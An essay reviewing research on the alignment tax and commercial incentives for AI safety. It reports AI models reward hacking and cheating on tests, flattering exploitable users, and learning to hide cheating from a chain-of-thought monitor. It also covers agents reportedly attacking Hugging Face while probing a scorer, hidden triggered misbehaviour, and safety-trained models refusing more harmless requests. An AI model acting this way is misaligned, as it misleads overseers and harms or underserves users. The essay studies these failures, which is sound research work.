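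Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. Training on DirectRefusal cut the model's average score on four reasoning and knowledge tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model restate the examples in its own words and trained it on those versions instead, it averaged 48.7% and answered safely 96.3% of the time. The safety rate was 99.5% with the original examples and 38.3% before any safety training. Most of the loss in test scores had therefore come from making the model imitate unfamiliar text. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests and that the training elicited this ability.

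Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, changed how the model learns. Ordinary imitation gives equal weight to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an example, but Fu and colleagues found that the difference between a safe answer and an unsafe one lies mostly in the first ten or so tokens. In their method, the model writes its own answers. A frozen copy of the model, with added instructions to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, gives its probabilities for each next token. Training moves the model towards those probabilities and changes little where the two already agree.

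After this training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 86.6% on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, up from 84.0%, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 27.3% to 1.9%. The whole gain in the average came from the two programming tests, and the other three scores fell slightly. Training on SafeChain raised one of the programming scores by almost as much while making the model more harmful overall, so the apparent negative tax may have little to do with safety. Of the four other models, one gained 0.6 points and three lost between 0.3 and 3.7, with the smallest model losing the most. All five models refused more harmless requests than before, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.8% to 6.2%.

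*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Another model graded each answer to a harmful request on whether the reasoning identified the danger, whether any of the text was harmful, whether the answer agreed with the reasoning, and whether the refusal offered useful advice. The researchers mixed in mathematics and programming problems, and calculated separately how the safety training and this reasoning training would change the parameters. They then removed any part of the safety change that would have undone some of the reasoning change.

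Reasoning and knowledge scores barely changed. The average went from 45.9% to 47.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 64.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 73.4% to 73.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model. One of the tests in that average has only 30 questions, so differences this small mean little. But the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and it reached 47.7% without extra training on harmless examples. Many of these prompts resemble harmful ones by design, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals than that, though still more than before.

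A developer can also train a model to reason over a written safety policy before it answers, hoping that it will work out whether a request is acceptable instead of matching it to remembered examples. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment. Outside researchers have measured the loss in capability from similar training using STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples of such reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 cut the average score of the model s1.1-7B from 57.8% to 40.7%. Sun and colleagues found much smaller losses of about 4 points for their 7-billion-parameter model and 5 for their 14-billion-parameter one. Both studies used the same examples, so the size of the loss must depend heavily on the model, the tests and the training settings. Neither study tested OpenAI's own procedure.

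Reasoning looks better for safety in a comparison of finished models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models, and the three safest, two of them from OpenAI, all reason before they answer. But finished models differ in many other ways, and Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training made a model less safe, so the ability to reason can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the tax can be positive, zero or negative

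Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric account. Suppose that safety and some capability each correspond to a direction in the model's internal representation (the numbers it computes as it processes text), with an angle α between them. Suppose also that training can shift the representation by a distance of at most B. Then the largest possible safety gain, ΔS, for a given change in capability, ΔC, is

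ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose B is 1. If the angle is 90 degrees, training can gain a full unit of safety without affecting capability. At 60 degrees, training directly for safety also adds half a unit of capability, so the tax is negative. At 120 degrees, it removes half a unit of capability. Training that holds capability fixed would still get 87% of the safety gain, because it gives up only the part of the movement that points against capability. Sun and colleagues' correction uses the same idea.

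Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos²α, which is the same at 60 degrees as at 120, so it measures how strongly safety and capability affect each other but not whether the effect is a gain or a loss. Young also predicts that part of the overlap comes from squeezing many features into a limited number of dimensions, and that this part shrinks as models get larger, while the rest reflects real relationships in the data. This would be consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that only the smaller models showed a tax. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a simple direction. There is some evidence of this for refusals, but it is a much bigger assumption for everything a system tries to do.

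Averaging model weights can restore some of the abilities a model loses in RLHF, without further training. The developer sets each parameter somewhere between its values before and after RLHF. A study by Lin and colleagues, included in AE Studio's 2025 list, found that this kept more of the original abilities for a given amount of alignment than more complicated methods did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss remained.

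### Filters around the model

Some safety methods leave the model unchanged. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that read users' prompts and the main model's output, and block exchanges that appear to seek help with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version increased the computing needed to run the main model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

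*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both the compute its filters used and the share of traffic they flagged. Checking each answer together with its prompt caught more attacks but made the filters use about 50% more compute. The researchers then added a lighter first check for all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the full check. They later replaced the first check with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed, which needs almost no extra compute. The final system used less than one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the full check on every exchange, and it flagged 0.05% of live traffic. If the early figure of 23.7% is a fair starting point, the filters now add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. This is a rough estimate because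 the main model changed in the meantime.

Filters don't change what a model tries to do, so on the narrow definition they aren't alignment at all. They belong in the comparison because a developer can buy them instead:

| Method | Model and measure | Before and after | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | s1.1-32B, mathematics and science | 63.4% → 32.5% | Cost | Huang and colleagues |
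| Refusals with long reasoning | s1.1-32B, mathematics and science | 63.4% → 56.3% | Cost | Huang and colleagues |
| Fixed refusals in the model's own words | s1.1-7B, reasoning and knowledge | 57.8% → 48.7% | Cost | Xie and colleagues |
| Reasoning over a written policy | s1.1-7B, reasoning and knowledge | 57.8% → 40.7% | Cost | Xie and colleagues |
| Reasoning over a written policy | 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, mathematics, code and knowledge | 73.4% → 68.7% | Cost | Sun and colleagues |
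| Training on the model's own answers | Qwen3-8B, mathematics, science and code | 84.0% → 86.6% | Gain, in code only | Fu and colleagues |
| Training on the model's own answers | Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics, science and code | 51.7% → 48.0% | Cost | Fu and colleagues |
| Graded safety rewards, conflicts removed | 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, mathematics, code and knowledge | 65.5% → 64.8% | Neutral | Sun and colleagues |
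| Graded safety rewards, conflicts removed | The same model, harmless prompts refused | 4.7% → 22.3% | Cost | Sun and colleagues |
| Averaging weights | Models after RLHF, general abilities | Slight loss remains | Small cost | *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* |
| Early filters | Claude, computing to run the model | Up 23.7% | Cost | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
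| Recent filters | Claude, live traffic flagged | 0.05% | Nearly neutral | Cunningham and colleagues |

The studies average different tests, so the rows are not comparable. Still, the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost in early 2025 now look like the result of a crude method, since by late 2026 researchers could make models refuse harmful requests with almost no loss in mathematics. The models still tended to refuse harmless requests too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

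RLHF therefore looks unusual among safety methods. With better technique, several other methods now reduce capability only a little, but there is no good evidence that any of them improves it. Most of these studies also count a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests, which is a small part of trying to do what people intend.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

The studies of safety training measure what a method changes in a single model. Claims that alignment is advancing are usually based on comparing a model with its successor, which is also more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks would improve anyway as models became more capable. They use the term in their title, *Safetywashing*, for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

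Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks, so they used it as each model's capability score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

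Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one reverses the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark at that level is hardly more distinct from capability than another capability test. They called anything below 40% low. A higher score means a safer model on every benchmark here:

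| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past refusals | −31% |
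| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The choice of formula alone can cause this. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's confidence estimates are, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. Another model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident but scores 0.0925. The Brier score favors the more accurate model here, even though people might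 take it for a measure of honesty about uncertainty.

A high correlation may mean that the benchmark measures only capability, or that more capability really brings the safety property with it. In the second case, the problem should fade as models improve, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else. Even then, a rising score would not be evidence that alignment methods were improving, since the developer could have got the same result by training a larger model.

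Ren and colleagues go further and call some of the distinctions between alignment and capability "distinctions without a difference", but their results don't support that for alignment in the narrow sense. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, so they reward competence. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise right and wrong, improved with capability, while scores on tests of how models behave in adventure games and how readily they agree with users worsened. That is roughly the difference between what a system can do and what it tries to do. Ren and colleagues mention a similar distinction, between moral knowledge and behavioural tendencies, but warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark.

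The correlations describe models available in 2024 and can change when developers change their training, so Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing them regularly. If a developer reports that its new model does better on TruthfulQA, customers learn something about the model's accuracy but very little about its aims. A fall in sycophancy would be better evidence, because the more capable 2024 models were usually more sycophantic.

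## What commercial alignment work leaves unsolved

Customers pay for systems that follow instructions and give answers they like, and developers have become good at supplying both. Stronger systems will do more work that customers can't check. People will then depend on a system trying to do the work well even when nobody can tell whether it has. Developers profit from that kind of alignment only where it overlaps with the kind customers notice.

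### When capability has to wait for alignment

The best reason to expect a large overlap is that, for many valuable tasks, nobody can train a useful system until they find a way to convey what they want. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this case in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

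Garfinkel's main example was a robot that cleans houses. If the developer trains it in simulation with a line of code that rewards it for reducing dust, the robot will throw out valuable objects that happen to be dusty and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. The developer can add a rule about which objects to throw away, but no simple line of code captures the difference between rubbish and a keepsake. Garfinkel pointed to two methods that safety researchers were developing for this problem: learning from people's feedback, as in RLHF, and watching a person clean to work out what that person cares about. He argued that until such methods work, nobody will have a robot they would want to let into a house, so progress on products depends on progress in giving systems the right goals.

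Garfinkel thought engineering usually works this way. The metal strip in a thermostat both makes it act as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady and enables it to do so. He therefore objected to thought experiments in which people first build a superintelligence and then have to choose its goal. Lempel asked whether the argument depended on the robot having only one job. Garfinkel replied that generality is a matter of degree. The same robot could also do the shopping and answer email, and he saw no reason why its goals and abilities would start to develop separately as the list of tasks grew. If he is right, alignment research is less urgent than it seems, because it doesn't have to be finished by a deadline that depends only on progress in capabilities.

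GPT-3 fits this account well, since customers couldn't easily use its abilities until OpenAI trained it to carry out requests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero fits badly, because it became far better at mathematics when trained with a reward for correct answers, which anyone can specify. Capability depends on alignment only where a good result is hard to define, which isn't the case in much of mathematics and programming.

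Garfinkel also described how the argument could fail. A robot that shreds cushions is obviously faulty long before it is dangerous, but the faults in a plan for a city may take much longer to appear. Developers might improve alignment methods enough for an AI planner to produce sensible-looking plans, and cities might start using it while its aims were still slightly wrong in ways nobody could detect. He called this an "unhappy valley". He added that a system's goals might match ours in a familiar setting but differ in a new one, and that someone who wanted to cause destruction might carry on with a system that any normal developer would abandon. The need to sell a product therefore pushes a developer to improve alignment only until the product looks good enough to use.

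### How approval and intent come apart

Training on approval rewards whatever looks good to the judge. Suppose a customer wants a program that calculates delivery charges, and the developer tests the model's attempts on a few sample orders. The model can write a program that applies the customer's rules, or it can cheat by writing one that only lists the sample orders and their correct charges. The second program is useless for any other order, but it passes every test and earns the same reward as the first, so training makes it more likely too.

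A developer who notices this can pay someone to read the code. The reader will reject an obvious list of answers but may miss a subtler cheat, such as a program that handles ordinary orders properly but makes up a plausible charge for any order it can't process. Suppose half the passing programs are honest at first, 40% cheat obviously and 10% cheat subtly. The reader rewards honest programs and subtle cheats with 1 and obvious cheats with 0. With β at 0.5, the multiplying rule for RLHF raises the share of honest programs to 76% and cuts obvious cheating to 8%, but it raises subtle cheating to 15%.

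This is a real improvement, and customers would be right to prefer the new model. But the developer sees cheating fall by about four-fifths, when it has actually fallen by about half. Most of the remaining cheating is the kind the reader can't detect.

Harder tasks make cheating more rewarding relative to honest work. Suppose a cheat always passes the tests but, like an honest failure, earns nothing if the reader catches it. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, the reader has to catch over 40% of cheats for honest work to earn more on average. If honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, the reader has to catch over 90%. The developer can lower these thresholds by punishing cheats more heavily than failures, but the reader still has to find the cheats, and the code for harder tasks is probably harder to follow.

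When customers judge a model's answers, the equivalent of a subtle cheat is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small chat models on simulated user approval. Another language model predicted how satisfied each user would be, and that prediction was the reward. The models acted as a life coach, gave general advice or answered questions about politics. In each setting, half the users were easy to exploit, for example because they wanted someone to endorse a bad idea, and half were more cautious or open-minded.

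Some models learned to treat the two groups differently. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the AI replied "you'd be a fool not to try", but it suggested relaxation techniques to a stressed new parent who asked how to manage without cigarettes. The models didn't have to give harmful advice to earn high scores, since some did so through tone or a personal touch instead.

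Larger models were not reliably safer. Eshuijs and colleagues compared each model's size with how much more harmfully it treated the exploitable users than other users. Larger models exploited users less as life coaches (rank correlation −0.84), but more as general advisers (+0.81) and in politics (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues attributed the reversal to features such as the model's role and whether it had to infer what the user wanted to hear. The life coach received an explicit description of the user's weaknesses. A plausible explanation is that the other two settings favored models that could infer those weaknesses. One mid-sized life coach resisted for the first half of training and then became worse than the two smallest models, so an early check would have missed the problem.

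The researchers had chosen models that Ren and colleagues had already scored on safety benchmarks, so they could check whether the scores predicted the harm. Most of the scores did not predict it. The exception was the sycophancy benchmark, which predicted it well for the general adviser. The study used simulated users and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in commercial products. But a similar failure did reach one in 2025.

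### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together caused this by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

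The usual commercial measures all supported releasing the model. It did well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small group of customers who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the checks before launch measured it. The company trusted the customers' approval over the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

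The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen from early use and feedback that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The market did help here. Approval in a small trial had encouraged the mistake, but the response from the full user base helped expose it within days, because excessive flattery is easy to recognise once enough people have seen it. Customers would be much less likely to notice and complain about errors in a city plan, or in a safety test that an AI has written for its successor.

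In remarks quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe called including thumbs-up data at all "risky", because he didn't think people understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI defended the buttons as a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something did go wrong. Both can be true, because a thumbs-down is stronger evidence of a fault than a thumbs-up is that there isn't one.

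### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also behave worse elsewhere. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, which some of the same researchers published in 2025. A model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, though its training included neither.

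Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking could have the same effect. Models that learned to cheat in environments from the company's own production training also misbehaved on safety tests and realistic agentic tasks. A flaw in a programming test can therefore affect a model's behavior in other settings as well as the quality of its code.

Anthropic first tried RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misbehaviour disappeared from tests that also resembled chats. A customer who only chatted with the model would have thought the problem was solved, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some agentic tests.

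A different remedy, called inoculation prompting, worked better. During training, the developer adds an instruction saying that the cheating is allowed. The idea is that a model has learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with bad intentions. If the instructions permit the cheating, it no longer implies bad intentions, so training is less likely to strengthen them. The method doesn't stop the cheating itself, but Anthropic reported that it cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and said that the company had started using it to train Claude.

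Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether remedies of this kind remove the misbehaviour or only make it harder to find. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless recipes and fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. When the poisonous recipes made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

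Insecure code produced a larger effect. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When told to format its answers like computer code, it gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3% of the time. Training on good conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, worked much better. After 10,000 conversations, the rate was about 0.4% even with the code format. That was still ten times the rate without that format, but most developers would call the treatment a success.

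The results for inoculation were mixed. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. That instruction later acted as a trigger. With it, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In another experiment, the training material hinted at the persona of Adolf Hitler, and the inoculating instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without any instruction, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler. But some versions did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character, a trigger that a developer would have struggled to guess. A different inoculating instruction had far fewer triggers, and the researchers caution against generalising from either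 instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues think Anthropic got better results partly because its models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning. Their experiments give only limited support to the second reason. In one model, adding reasoning to the training examples cut the triggered rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, but examples from the same source with the reasoning deleted cut it to 6.3%, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the drop. All these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning rather than full reinforcement learning, and they show that hidden misbehaviour is possible, but not how common it is in products.

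None of these models had to recognise that it was being tested. Each behaved badly when a prompt resembled its training material, and ordinary test prompts didn't resemble it. A model that could recognise tests would create a worse problem, since it could behave well whenever a prompt seemed to be a test. Testing more situations helps with the first problem. Tests help with the second only if the model can't distinguish them from real use, which becomes harder to ensure as models get better at detecting details.

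### Repairs and patches

How much these failures matter depends on whether researchers repair the underlying faults, as Rohin Shah expected, or only patch the symptoms. In his interview with AI Impacts, Shah guessed that people who expected patches were thinking of the field's habit of applying computing power to a problem until it finds rules of thumb that seem to work. Asya Bergal raised a harder case, in which a system deceives people and researchers mistake the deception for an ordinary error on unfamiliar input. Shah thought someone would investigate why the system had failed to mention something important, but he admitted he had no particular argument that the mistake couldn't happen.

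OpenAI responded to the flattering GPT-4o with both kinds of fix. The new system prompt was a patch, and restoring the old model undid the damage without correcting the cause. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when customers in a trial liked the model. These repairs to how OpenAI decides what to release support Shah. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised to refine the core training techniques, but the company did not say that it would stop training on users' approval.

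Anthropic's work supports him more clearly. Training on chats was the kind of patch that critics predict, and it failed as they predict. But Anthropic's own researchers discovered the failure, published it and adopted a better method. Inoculation is still only a partial repair, because it neither removes the opportunities to cheat nor gives the model a reason not to take them.

The clearest example of a harmful patch comes from OpenAI's research on chains of thought. Its researchers rewarded a model for cheating but penalised it for reasoning openly about it. The model learned to cheat in ways that a monitor reading its reasoning could not detect. A developer who trained this way would see fewer signs of cheating in the model's reasoning and might believe the cheating had stopped. OpenAI published the result as a warning to other developers.

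*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a blog post written soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, speculates that the company had already made this mistake with its reasoning model o3. Some of o3's chains of thought are barely intelligible and refer to "watchers". A reader of the post gave two good reasons to doubt this. In a comparison of several models, o3's reasoning was about as useful for detecting misbehaviour as that of similar models. A researcher who had seen o3's reasoning at various stages of training also attributed the strange prose to an earlier stage, in which the model learned by imitation, so it may not be concealment.

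The post's main charge is that OpenAI trains for surface behaviour and neglects the motives underneath, and that Anthropic does better. Its author later wrote that a prediction about Claude being better had failed, and told readers to give the argument less weight as a result. Readers pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, from the same period as OpenAI's o3, was just as prone to reward hacking. One recalled recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which both companies' 2026 models cheated at high rates on cybersecurity tasks, with OpenAI's perhaps one and a half to two times worse. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

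This persistence is the best evidence against Shah's optimism. He was right that weaker systems would misbehave in survivable ways first, and that researchers would study the failures seriously. But developers knew about reward hacking well before 2026 and had strong commercial reasons to fix it, and their newest models still did it. Lazy or hasty patching would not fully explain that, and it seems more likely that nobody has a complete fix.

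People disagree about what a complete fix would look like. The post recommends that developers give a model good values before reinforcement learning begins, so that it has its own reasons to preserve them during training. A reader replied that a model which protects its values would also resist people who needed to correct them, and that intense reinforcement learning tends to override whatever values a model starts with. The reader preferred inoculation but said it wasn't very reliable. Customers can't settle this dispute, because both kinds of model might behave identically until somebody tried to change one.

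Some critics argue that RLHF makes deeper fixes less likely, because it removes the embarrassing symptoms that would otherwise prompt researchers to look for a cause. Defenders reply that researchers can still study models trained without it. Researchers can also use RLHF to create the problem on purpose, by training a model to satisfy a poor judge and having a better judge inspect the results. Defenders also doubt that companies without RLHF would have looked for deeper fixes, since they could have hidden the symptoms in cruder ways.

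The experiments on emergent misalignment support the defenders' point about creating problems on purpose, because researchers learned which treatments failed by giving models hidden faults. But Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing trips because they had written the fish recipes used in training. A developer who hasn't noticed a fault in its training data doesn't know which question to ask, and standard tests may not show that anything is wrong.

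### Safety that customers don't pay for

Even if commercial alignment work fully succeeded, some dangers would remain. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen calls alignment work a form of "market-supplied safety". In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that RLHF made ChatGPT more polite, which pleased users, governments and the press, and that the product's success then helped start a race towards much more powerful systems. Companies will keep paying for this kind of alignment because it makes their products acceptable. They have much less reason to pay for protection against other people's use of the same technology, such as measures that keep biological weapons hard to make.

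Nielsen doubts that aligned products can themselves provide that protection. Militaries and criminals will want systems that follow different rules, and they can adapt the methods that aligned the commercial ones. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a published model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. He compares alignment researchers to a swimmer who starts lifting weights to strengthen weak arms and continues long after it has stopped helping. He believes that many people working at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similar more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

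Nielsen's argument doesn't depend on commercial alignment being shallow. In the hands of a murderous cult, a system that faithfully did what its user intended, even when nobody could check, would be more dangerous than an unreliable one. It is harder to judge whether alignment work has done net harm, because that depends on how much sooner powerful systems will arrive because of it, which Nielsen doesn't estimate. Still, he identifies a limit that better training can't remove: a company loses customers when its own product misbehaves, but it may lose none when a stranger modifies another company's.

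## Why a developer would keep extending an early system

A developer can't earn much from an ability that customers can't use, so it has a commercial reason to work on both alignment and capability. If a model can complete 80% of customers' tasks when it tries to, but tries to do what the customer meant only half the time, customers get what they wanted 40% of the time. Ten more percentage points of capability would raise that to 45%, and ten more points of alignment would raise it to 48%, so alignment is the better investment. Once the model tries to do what customers meant 95% of the time, they get what they wanted 76% of the time. Perfect alignment would then raise that only to 80%, while ten more points of capability would raise it to about 86%. A developer that wants to maximize profit will therefore keep working on whichever is further behind.

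The process can also sustain itself. A usable product brings in revenue, which pays for a larger model, and the developer must then make that model's new abilities usable too. Failures in use create demand for repairs. For example, complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o led OpenAI to promise new tests before each launch.

But the developer's estimate of alignment accounts only for the flaws somebody notices. If five of those 95 points come from work that only looks right, the developer will go back to working on capability too early.

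### Windfalls and who finds them

Some people who build AI products use the term "alignment windfall" for a safety investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve the company's finances over the next 3 to 12 months. A safety investment that would leave the company worse off over that period is an "alignment tax."

This definition depends on timing. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on tools for inspecting its models, and the tools would prevent $30 million of losses in the third year. That would be an excellent investment, but it would count as a tax, and a company that needs results this year might not spend the money.

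RLHF is the standard example of a windfall. It took little computing but required engineers, researchers and paid labellers. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, estimated that it made up 5 to 20% of the total cost of the instruction-following GPT-3. Customers strongly preferred the resulting model. Training a model to refuse some requests can also pay, because no company would want to sell one that suggests murder. An early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful suggested targeted assassination to a volunteer tester as a way to slow AI progress.

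Another candidate is to split a hard question into small steps that people can check, instead of training a larger model to answer it directly. Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, works this way because its users' reputations depend on the answers. Its customers are unusual, though, and most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe won't pay extra to inspect the reasoning.

Other safety work can reduce a system's performance or add expense without an immediate return. Training an image-recognition model to withstand deliberately misleading pictures, for example, tends to make it worse at recognizing ordinary ones. Preparing a system for situations unlike any in its training data costs money now and may bring no return until such a situation arises.

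Companies can choose only among the windfalls they know about. Startups tend to plan a month or two ahead and improve whatever already works, so they find windfalls close to their existing products. A company that finds one has reason to keep it secret. University researchers can explore stranger ideas and publish what they learn, but many can't afford the computing power to test those ideas on large models. A profitable safety method could therefore go unused for years.

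Governments and customers can also make safety work profitable. If the law requires a safety test, a developer must pass it to sell its product. Volvo built its brand on crumple zones and airbags because car buyers understood crashes. AI companies have mostly tried to avoid embarrassment instead, with good reason. Alphabet, Google's parent company, briefly lost about $100 billion of market value after an advertisement for its chatbot contained a factual error. A company that builds safer systems may also find it easier to recruit, since many researchers care what they are helping to build.

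Some critics doubt that outsiders achieve much by looking for windfalls. They argue that companies will solve the problems they can see anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that are harder to see. The usual reply is that solving the visible problems sooner lets researchers start sooner on the next ones. This holds only if somebody does start on them, and the incentive to sell a product doesn't ensure that anyone will.

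Individual researchers face similar incentives. In early 2023, one research group discussed several ways to improve language models' results, including letting them write out their thinking. The group didn't publish the ideas because it judged that they would mainly advance capability. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. Funders could hardly have rewarded the group for withholding its ideas, since anyone can claim to have withheld a dangerous idea.

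### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the most important case for the claim that alignment work has commercial value. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by one outside estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. In early 2023, people worried about AI risk argued over how much RLHF had contributed to this success. Critics of RLHF research thought safety researchers had given the industry a technique it had been missing. Defenders, including some of the method's developers, thought most of the success had other causes.

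The critics started from the long gap between GPT-3, which developers had been able to use since 2020, and ChatGPT. Nothing comparable to ChatGPT had happened in that time, and RLHF seemed to be the only substantial difference between the two systems. If other companies had been about to adopt RLHF, the critics said, they would already have had teams working on it. The one clear exception was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

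The defenders gave more credit to how OpenAI presented the product. GPT-3 was mainly a tool for programmers, whereas ChatGPT was a conversational assistant on a free web page. The underlying model had also improved since 2020, and most people hadn't noticed. The defenders compared a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on good examples with one also trained with RLHF, and judged the difference real but modest. They thought a chatbot trained only on good conversations would have caused about as much excitement.

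Users' impressions didn't settle the matter. One person found conversations with the version tuned on examples unimpressive, then thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. But ChatGPT also seemed to keep track of longer conversations, which probably had little to do with RLHF. In the earlier InstructGPT study, labellers usually preferred the model with RLHF to the one trained only on demonstrations, but that doesn't show the weaker model would have failed as a product.

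The critics estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. They guessed that total investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. They thought this total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion, which the critics found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

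The defenders objected that if this method also gave credit to GPT-3, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Google's early caution, which must also have mattered, the credit would soon add up to more than the investment that was actually in doubt. But independent causes partly cancel out, because some raise investment while others lower it. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would typically move the total by about $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. A defender conceded this point, so the $10 billion figure isn't absurd, though it is still based on guesses.

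The two sides then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5% of the critics' estimate of total investment, and the defenders were willing to accept an increase of that size. When spending is growing quickly, a small percentage increase brings it forward by only a short time. For example, if investment grows by half every year, an extra 3% means it reaches each level just under four weeks sooner. Progress would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on researchers and ideas.

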